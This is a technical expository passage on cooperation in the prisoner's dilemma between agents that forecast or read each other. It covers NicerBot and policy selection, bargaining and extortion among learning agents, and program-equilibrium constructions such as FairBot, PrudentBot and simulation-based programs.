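Kosoy's agent learns from reward to limit its computing before it decides, whereas in policy selection the designer sets that limit by choosing f. Nobody has to pick f in her approach, but the agent needs many rounds with similar predictors. Demski's practice problems are meant to replace those rounds with reasoning, but nobody in the exchange proved that what an agent learns on small problems will carry over to the large one.

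## The prisoner's dilemma with a partner who forecasts you

In the prisoner's dilemma, the predictor is another player with its own payoffs, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which fills a box according to a fixed rule and gains nothing from what the agent does. A partner who foresees that the agent will cooperate may cooperate in return or defect for the larger payoff. Being predictable therefore helps the agent only if its policy gives the partner a reason to cooperate.

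### The payoffs

Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game between identical programs, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let the agent cooperate with probability p and the partner with probability q. If they randomise independently, the partner's expected payoff is

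2pq + 3p(1 − q) + 0 × (1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2p − q

and the agent's is 1 + 2q − p. In other words, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Because these amounts simply add up, the formula also holds if the players' random choices are correlated.

For any fixed p, the partner does best by setting q to 0, which is the usual argument for defecting.

### Why exploring single actions teaches defection

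Garrabrant pointed out that an agent exploring over single actions will learn to defect even against a similarly powerful player that tries to imitate it. Suppose the imitator cooperates with probability equal to the market price of "the agent cooperates". The agent explores on 1 percent of days, and the market can't predict which ones.

If the agent usually cooperates, the imitator cooperates 99 percent of the time. The agent then earns 1.98 on average when it cooperates and 2.98 when it defects to explore, so it switches to defecting. Once it usually defects, the imitator cooperates only 1 percent of the time, and the agent earns 1.02 on average when it defects and 0.02 when it cooperates to explore. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in both cases, but the switch lowers the agent's overall average from 1.99 to 1.01.

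Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a theorem that accounts for this result. Each player submits a program, which receives some information about the other program before acting. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit, any information that program might receive and any action, it could submit a different program that takes that action and looks the same to the other player. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation over programs are the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, meaning the pairs of actions from which neither player gains by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such pair is mutual defection. An agent that explores unpredictably is in a similar position, because it can defect without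 changing its partner's forecast.

Training on single choices can have the same effect on a language model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment in which training graded each choice against the choices in other samples from the same model. This pushed the model towards defecting against its own copy.

If its exploration is predictable, the agent learns to cooperate with the imitator, because it earns 2 when it predictably cooperates and 1 when it predictably defects. But it still learns to defect against a partner who maximises their own payoff. If that partner foresees p = 1, their payoff is 3 − q, so they defect and the agent gets 0. If they foresee p = 0, they also defect, and the agent gets 1.

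### Policies that respond to the forecast

The agent can change the partner's incentives by letting its own probability of cooperating depend on the partner's. Suppose it follows the policy p = a + sq, where a and s are constants. The partner's payoff becomes

1 + 2(a + sq) − q = 1 + 2a + (2s − 1)q

If s is greater than 1/2, this increases with q, so the partner gains by cooperating more until p reaches 1. Each extra percentage point of cooperation directly lowers the partner's payoff by 0.01, but it also raises the agent's probability of cooperating by s points, which adds 0.02s to the partner's payoff. If the agent's probability is fixed, s = 0 and the partner gets nothing in return for cooperating.

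*Predictable Exploration* proposes NicerBot, a policy with s = 1. NicerBot estimates the probability q that its partner will cooperate, then cooperates with probability q + ε, capped at 1. The table below gives the payoffs when ε = 0.05 and the estimates are accurate. Its second column shows what the partner would get from an agent that cooperates half the time regardless.

| Partner's q | Partner's payoff if p is always 0.5 | NicerBot's p | Partner's payoff against NicerBot | NicerBot's payoff |
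|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The threshold of 1/2 also appears in work on human cooperation. *Translucent Players* (2016) models a player who thinks that the partner intends to cooperate with probability β, and that if the player switched to defecting, the partner would find out with probability α and defect too. If cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, then cooperating is rational in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if αβb > c. With b = 2 and c = 1, αβ must be greater than 1/2. This product is the amount by which the partner's probability of cooperating drops when the player switches, so it plays the same role as s.

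The partner doesn't need to know the agent's exact policy for this to work. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies players who see only a number that measures how different their policies are. In one example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate.

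Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The other player now sees a number 0.1 higher, so it cooperates 10 percent less often. The first player sees the same increase and also has a lower threshold, so it cooperates 20 percent less often. The other player's cooperation therefore falls exactly half as much as the first player's, a slope of 1/2. With the payoffs used here, the first player saves 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.2 because the other player does too, so it gains nothing. If cooperating gave the other player 3 instead of 2, the first player would lose 0.3 and be worse off.

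### NicerBot against itself and others

When two NicerBots play each other, each cooperates with a probability slightly higher, by ε, than the one it forecasts for the other. If both start out expecting defection and ε is 0.05, they cooperate with probability 0.05, then 0.10 after updating their forecasts, and so on until both cooperate with certainty at the twentieth step. This is the only pair of probabilities for which both forecasts are accurate. Without the added ε, two players who copied each other's probability could get stuck at any level. For example, if each expected the other to cooperate 30 percent of the time, both would do so and both forecasts would be correct.

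Full cooperation between NicerBots is not an equilibrium, however. NicerBot already cooperates with certainty when q = 1 − ε, so the partner gets nothing in return for the last bit of cooperation. The partner's best reply is to stop there, which gives

1 + 2 − (1 − ε) = 2 + ε

and leaves NicerBot with 1 + 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 2 − 2ε. Demski acknowledged this and suggested that play might bounce around near NicerBot without settling on it. He offered NicerBot as a plausible outcome of policy selection, not as something he had proved, and said he didn't know what range of behaviour was possible.

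A small change to the policy removes this incentive. The agent cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the partner's probability q, so that p = ε + (1 − ε)q. The partner's payoff is then 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q. If ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with q, reaching 2 at q = 1. Two agents with this policy still reach full cooperation, and neither can do better by switching. Against a partner who always defects, the modified policy loses the same small amount as NicerBot.

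*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* also criticises NicerBot for not being a best response to itself, and proposes an alternative called ProbabilisticFairBot. Each player receives one random sample of what the other will do, which is "cooperate" with exactly the probability that the other player cooperates. ProbabilisticFairBot copies the sample, or cooperates if there is none. The probabilities come from an imagined endless sequence in which one player moves without a sample, the other receives that move as its sample and responds, the first receives that response as its sample, and so on. Two ProbabilisticFairBots cooperate at every step. Because ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates with the same probability as its partner (p = q), the partner gets 1 + q and does best by always cooperating.

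A commenter on the post objected that real agents have no device that gives them accurate samples. They would have to work out the result of the endless exchange themselves, and a partner could behave well in every finite exchange but defect in the infinite one. To guard against this, each player would need a proof that the other follows the rules, and players who can find such proofs might as well use them to cooperate directly.

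The post also objects that NicerBot has no obvious variant that exploits unconditional cooperators, and that it doesn't look like something a general decision theory would produce. Against an unconditional cooperator, NicerBot gets 2, while defecting would get 3. Policy selection partly answers the second objection, because NicerBot is only one of the policies the agent can try.

*Predictable Exploration* describes how this might happen. The agent occasionally explores into NicerBot. A partner who can see this does best by cooperating nearly all the time, so the agent earns about 1.90 on those occasions, compared with 1 for predictably defecting and 0 for predictably cooperating. The early market learns this, and the agent starts to select NicerBot on ordinary days too.

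The outcome depends on the partner. *Predictable Exploration* notes that the simpler logical-inductor agents, which follow causal or evidential decision theory and explore over single actions, defect against NicerBot. Their exploration doesn't affect NicerBot's forecast, so they never learn that NicerBot rewards cooperation.

NicerBot doesn't lose much to these agents. Compared with always defecting, it loses ε against a partner who always defects and gains 1 − 2ε against one who gives the best reply. If a share x of partners give the best reply and the rest always defect, NicerBot does better than always defecting when x > ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, it breaks even when one partner in 19 gives the best reply.

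Such partners may be harder to get. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation pays each player −1 and full defection −5. The networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In the 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended in defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. In 28 other runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of these ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.77.

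Oesterheld and colleagues attribute the difference to a bootstrapping problem, in which responding to similarity is useful only if the other player already does so. Exploring over policies could help, because the agent sometimes becomes NicerBot before it has any evidence that doing so is useful. But the partner also has to notice this, and if both agents select their policies at the same step, neither can see the other's choice when making its own. Demski expected the outcome to change dramatically if the agents used different functions f(n), and left the game theory between policy-selection agents as an open question.

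He did suggest that it would resemble correlated equilibria more than Nash equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player gains by departing from its assigned action. The agents can base their policies on the price of any mathematical statement, even one unrelated to the game. For example, two agents might use the same digit of π to decide which of them gets the slightly better terms. A shared signal about single actions would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting earns 1 more whatever the signal is, so the agents would have to use it to coordinate their policies.

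### A partner that holds out for more

A more sophisticated partner may refuse to cooperate with NicerBot in the hope of getting a more generous policy, which *Predictable Exploration* calls "NicerBot++".

Suppose the partner defects unless the agent's policy is at least as generous as p = q + δ, where δ is larger than ε. If the agent agrees, the agent always cooperates and the partner cooperates with probability 1 − δ. The partner gets 2 + δ and the agent gets 2 − 2δ. If the agent refuses and both defect, each gets 1. An agent that takes the demand as given therefore does better by agreeing whenever δ is less than 1/2.

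| Demand δ | Partner cooperates with probability | Partner's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.49 | 1.02 |

The partner can get nearly 2.5 by raising δ towards 1/2, which leaves the agent with barely more than it would get from mutual defection. The two payoffs add up to 4 − δ, so as δ rises, the partner gains less than the agent loses.

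The partner can impose these terms by choosing when to cooperate, which in effect trains the agent. If the partner defects against NicerBot, NicerBot earns 0.95, which is less than the 1 the agent would get by always defecting, so NicerBot's value in the early market falls. When exploration eventually produces a policy that meets the partner's demand, the partner cooperates, and the agent learns that being generous earns it more.

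The partner gets a lower payoff while it holds out. With ε = 0.05, it gets 1.10 by defecting against NicerBot, instead of the 2.05 it could have had. If it ends up with δ = 0.45, it gets 2.45, which is 0.40 more than NicerBot would have given it. It therefore needs about 2.4 later games to make up for each game in which it holds out. Holding out makes sense only if the partner will play the agent many more times, or if the agent's early market can predict the refusal, so that the agent gives in without a test.

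The agent could use the same tactic. If the partner takes the agent's policy as given, the agent can choose p = 0.51q. The partner then gets 1 + 0.02q, so it cooperates fully, which gives it 1.02 and the agent 2.49. The advantage goes to whichever player's policy the other treats as settled, so the players can end up racing to commit first. If each insists on better terms than the other will accept, both get 1.

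This range of possible deals is not specific to NicerBot. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a pair of strategies gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself, which is 1 here, then some signal about the players' policies makes that pair an equilibrium. In their example, which uses the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time. This is the hold-out's deal with δ = 1/3, and it gives the first player 1.33 and the second 2.33.

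They also found conditions that rule out unequal deals. The theorem covers symmetric games in which the effects of the two players' actions simply add up, as they do here. The signal has to treat the players alike, and no policy may look more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. A player must also be able to choose any strategy while looking about as different from the other player as possible. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Roughly, a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy and do better. A partner who can forecast the agent's whole policy learns much more than how similar the two of them are, so the theorem doesn't rule out the kind of hold-out described above.

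In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a compromise between giving in and refusing. The agent may accept terms it considers unfair, but it should make sure that the more unfair the terms are, the less the other player gets. The other player then has no incentive to claim a self-serving standard of fairness, but two players who honestly disagree can still cooperate to some extent.

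Suppose the agent considers a payoff of 2 each to be fair. If the partner demands an extra δ, the agent accepts with probability r, and otherwise both players defect and get 1 each. The partner's expected payoff is then 1 + r(1 + δ), which is less than 2 if r is less than 1/(1 + δ). For δ = 0.25, that threshold is 80 percent, so the agent could accept 78 percent of the time. The partner's expected payoff would be 1.975, less than the 2 it would get by asking for equal terms, and the agent's would be 1.39, more than the 1 it would get by refusing outright. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which the player does not feel exploited.

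To follow such a rule, the agent has to recognise what the partner demands. NicerBot's only input is the probability that the partner will cooperate, so it can't distinguish a partner who always defects from one who is holding out. Demski mentions policies that depend on features of the partner's policy, which could make this distinction. *Predictable Exploration* suggests adding more stages, so that an earlier market determines how the agent will choose its policy. But this gives more power to a market with less information, and the post doesn't specify when a market is too early.

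### Extortion and cooperation in the repeated game

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward the other's cooperation in earlier rounds without having to forecast the other's policy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, but the infinitely repeated game also has cooperative equilibria. Players can still hold out for better terms, and an experiment with learning agents suggests what may happen when both do.

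Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. The payoffs are those in the table above minus 1, so each player gets 1 per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to infer it from the moves.

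The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. They learned to defect if they trained only against other learning agents or were told at the start who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents have to learn to adapt to an unknown opponent during a game.

To study the process in steps, the researchers first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent and adjust to it within the 100 rounds. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, making it cooperate on terms that favour the extorter. With one of the algorithms, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, or 2.25 in the payoffs used here. A hold-out with δ = 0.25 would get the same. An agent that adapts to whatever its partner rewards is therefore vulnerable to the kind of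 training that *Predictable Exploration* warned about.

Finally, the researchers let two extorters play each other and continue learning. Each pressed the other to cooperate more and still adapted to pressure itself, so both became more cooperative during a game. Further training reinforced the change. Pairs trained with the researchers' own algorithm, which plans using a learned model of the game, moved to cooperation. Pairs trained with a standard reinforcement learning method also moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later returned to mutual defection.

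Mutual extortion can lead to cooperation here because the players have many rounds in which to give way. In a single game, two policies produce mutual defection if each demands better terms than the other will accept. Agents that select policies could adjust their demands only between decisions, as their early markets learn from previous games, or before choosing, if they foresee the deadlock.

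## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other

NicerBot gets good results only from partners who can forecast its policy. The surest way to let a partner do that is to give it the policy in writing. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the payoffs are unchanged. A player can't change its behaviour without changing the program its opponent reads, so it can't make the undetectable deviations that rule out cooperation in the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues treat full access to source code as the limiting case of the partial information that agents normally have about each other.

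### Cooperating with exact copies

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, using a program that R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each found in the 1980s. The program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

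If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 2. If one submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So two CliqueBots are an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and defecting is the better move against any fixed action.

A program that cooperates only with identical programs will defect against one that follows the same rule but is written differently. Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Because the texts differ, both programs defect. An extra space would have the same effect. As LaVictoire and colleagues point out, Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of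 recursion theory, so even the inventors' programs don't match. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but the list helps only with programs that the player has thought of.

Although it seems more sensible to run the opponent's program and copy its move, two programs that do this never return an answer when they play each other. Each starts by running the other, which starts by running the first.

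### FairBot

FairBot replaces the simulation with a search for a proof. It cooperates with an opponent X if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

FairBot's move against another FairBot is harder to work out. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

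The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this first, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which PA proves P whenever it proves "if P is provable, then P". Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B. PA can establish both facts from the source code.
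2. PA therefore proves (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half.
4. Lines 3 and 2 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Since A and B both have proofs, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They don't need the same axioms either. A FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, because the proof relies only on PA, which the two systems share.

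The argument would work just as well for defection because, as Oesterheld notes, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. A program could instead look for a proof that its opponent defects, defect if it finds one, and cooperate otherwise. The same five lines show that two copies of this program will defect against each other. Filan compares the search to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so whether the copies cooperate or defect depends on which statement the programmer has them try to prove.

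Against DefectBot, a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects and gets 1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that two FairBots are an equilibrium for the same reason. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2. A player who switches to a program that cooperates 99 percent of the time has an expected payoff of only 0.01, because FairBot can't prove that the program will cooperate and therefore defects.

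Against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, FairBot quickly finds a proof and cooperates. It gets 2, although it could have had 3.

### PrudentBot and the limits of proof-based programs

Barasz and colleagues consider it a mistake for FairBot to cooperate with CooperateBot, though it might seem decent, and they illustrate why with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold wants to stay at home to avoid infecting others. The virus could have mutated into a form that would put its host in hospital, where it might start a larger outbreak, but it didn't. Technically the two are in a prisoner's dilemma and the virus has cooperated, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay it. The virus would have behaved the same way whatever its host did. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and act on the prediction.

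PrudentBot is their improved program. It cooperates with X if two conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, where PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

The second condition checks whether X cooperates with just anyone. CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

The check needs the extra axiom because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do and PA can't. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with FairBot or with copies of itself. With PA+1 for the second condition,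 FairBot passes the check, and the first condition leads to the same circular proof as between two FairBots.

The table gives the payoff each program gets against four opponents.

| Program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues proved that the logical formulas defining any two modal agents are enough to calculate how they act towards each other. They also proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents behave alike towards every program. CliqueBot lacks this property, so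 it is not a modal agent.

Another theorem concerns PrudentBot's check on how its opponent treats DefectBot. If a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with anything that provably cooperates with it, so PA can prove that both FairBot and CooperateBot will cooperate with this agent, which therefore can't distinguish them. To exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot, a modal agent has to consider how its opponent treats a third party.

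No program is best against every opponent, because for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Restricting the contest to modal agents doesn't help, because if two of them ever behave differently towards a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One such opponent cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet opponents like that by chance, but they found no satisfactory way to exclude them from a definition of the best program.

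FairBot and PrudentBot also follow fixed rules and never compare payoffs. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* proposed a program that compares them. For each action, it searches for the highest payoff it can prove the action guarantees, then takes the action with the highest guarantee. Against its own copy, it can prove "if I cooperate, I get at least 2", since the copy will take the same action. It therefore gets at least the payoff of mutual cooperation, without any rule that mentions cooperation.

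### Searches that stop

FairBot as defined so far can't run on a real computer, because it searches forever if there is no proof to find. Critch therefore studies a version, FairBot_k, that looks only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. If k is tiny, two such programs defect. We can't tell from Löb's theorem what they do for larger k, because the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proofs.

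Critch proved a version that does. Suppose a statement has a proof of k characters, and let E(k) be a length that is always enough to prove that it has one. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c × log k) for every constant c. The theorem says:

If PA proves, for all k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

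To apply this to FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its own copy" and let f(k) be k. PA can prove the required conditional from the program's code, so two FairBots cooperate if their limit is high enough and E(c × log k) grows more slowly than k, as the condition on f requires. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed proof system. E(c × log k) would then be roughly proportional to log k, and the condition would hold easily.

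A second theorem covers programs that differ in more than their text. Critch calls a program fair if it searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of its opponent's code, and cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. Longer opponents need longer proofs, so G has to grow with ℓ. The theorem requires G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f grows more slowly than k but faster than E(c × log k) for every c. If E(k) is proportional to k, f(k) can be (log₂ k)². Then f(2^ℓ) = ℓ², and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. Against an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, the program would search proofs of up to k + 7 million characters. Any two fair programs cooperate once both their values of k are above some threshold, even if those values differ.

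The theorem shows that a threshold exists but not how high it is. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Barasz and colleagues concede that even bounded versions of their programs might take intractably long to run.

### Proof as an imagined history

Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* offers another way to understand why FairBots cooperate. One can calculate what two modal agents do in stages, numbered from 0. At each stage, a statement counts as provable if it was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so everything counts as provable there. Each program really takes the action it eventually settles on.

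In these terms, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 and continues to cooperate until its opponent defects, then defects at every later stage. This is the "grim trigger" strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what the first program in each pair does.

| Pair | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
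| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Two FairBots cooperate at stage 0 and therefore at every later stage. The stages also explain why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, so a check that used PA alone would reject FairBot at every later stage. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent makes the check ignore stage 0. CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot at stage 1, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from stage 2 on.

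Grim trigger defects forever once its opponent defects, so it does badly against opponents that start cooperating late. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs, WaitFairBot_K, that defect up to stage K and from then on cooperate if the opponent has cooperated since stage K. FairBot starts defecting against such a program at stage 1, so it is already defecting when WaitFairBot_K becomes willing to cooperate. They state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has this problem when K is large enough, but omit the proof.

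Demski offers the analogy as an intuition, to suggest that even programs that only prove theorems learn from experience in a way, with the earlier stages as their experience. If so, reasoning about another player turns a one-shot game into a repeated one. Repeated games have cooperative equilibria, but they also have many bad ones, and players can't avoid these just by being rational.

### Copying a simulated opponent

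Proof-based programs need to prove things about the opponent, and Oesterheld doubts that this is possible for many programs in practice. His *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) returns to simulation, with a small change so that it ends. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

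Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first program cooperates at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs the second, which cooperates at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs the first again, and so on. The probability of more than k simulations is 0.95^(k + 1), which falls to zero as k grows. The average number of simulations is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and there are more than 100 only about 0.6 percent of the time. The innermost program always cooperates, and each of the others copies the one inside it, so both players are certain to cooperate.

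If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, which is the modified NicerBot policy from the previous section. The opponent's expected payoff is again 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q, so it does best by always cooperating if ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that lowers q from 1 to 0.95 reduces its expected payoff from 2 to 1.955, whereas against NicerBot the payoff would have risen to 2.05. FairBot would have treated this opponent much more harshly, by not cooperating at all.

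ProbabilisticFairBot, from the previous section, needed a device to supply accurate samples of the other player's behaviour. Here the source code supplies them. The opponent can't behave well in the simulation and badly in the real game, because it gets the same input in both. The program does slightly worse than FairBot against DefectBot, getting 1 − ε instead of 1. Like FairBot, it fails to exploit CooperateBot.

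Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated game that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The same construction turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games, and he proves that these programs inherit properties of the strategies.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers players who choose different kinds of program. It shows that a program that simulates its opponent can cooperate with one that searches for proofs. Suppose a FairBot with a bounded proof search meets the simulating program, which either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. If there is a short enough proof that the simulating program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, which makes the simulating program certain to cooperate. This is the conditional that Löb's theorem requires, so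 both programs cooperate if the search limit is high enough.

"Robust" has no formal definition in this research, and Oesterheld recalls a game theorist who found this strange. Most researchers agree that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written, but it is unclear, for example, how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5 percent of the time.

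### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that if programs can check for exact copies, a pair of payoffs is possible in equilibrium whenever the players can reach it by randomising independently and neither gets less than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, giving them 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. The first player accepts the lower payoff because the second player's program defects against anything but the agreed program.

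Oesterheld's original program can't sustain all of these outcomes, because it responds only to a single simulated move. It also fails in games with more than two players. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If ε is 0.05, the probability that the simulations ever end is at most about 5 percent.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024; published in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025) prevents endless simulation by having each program draw its number of earlier rounds, T, in advance. If T is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs in those earlier rounds and controls their random numbers so that each simulated program draws a smaller T, which keeps the simulations from nesting more than T deep. The program can also respond to the whole simulated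 history instead of only the last move. If it stores results instead of repeating simulations, its expected running time is finite.

Which outcomes these programs can sustain depends on whether they share a stream of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues proved that, if they do, they can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, the same holds for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, if the players can reach the outcome by randomising independently. The prisoner's dilemma used here is such a game, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Simulation can therefore sustain any outcome that gives both players more than 1, including very unequal ones.

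In some other games, players get less than full cooperation would give them. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers together enforce a payoff of 9 for everyone, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two can arrange for their simulations to reveal this at most three quarters of the time. Without shared random numbers, they find out independently, so both hire lawyers with a probability of only 9/16. Pirate 1 then gets 9, and otherwise gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, for an average of 10.75. The other punishment, defecting in return, leaves pirate 1 with about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 that pirate 1 gets from full cooperation, so full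 cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues proved that no other programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain it either, as long as they don't use endless loops as a punishment. With shared random numbers, the two pirates could punish on the same occasions, and full cooperation would be possible.

Nobody has a complete list of the outcomes that simulation can sustain without shared random numbers, and more sophisticated programs sometimes achieve more. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending the money doubles it, and player 2 can then keep all 6 dollars or return 4. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns 4, player 2 gains by keeping all 6 with a small probability x. Its expected payoff is (1 − x)(2 + 4x), which reaches a maximum of 2.25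 at x = 1/4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return 4, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − x)²(2 + 4x). This is never more than 2, so player 2 does best by always returning 4.

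## Matching pennies, where being predicted costs

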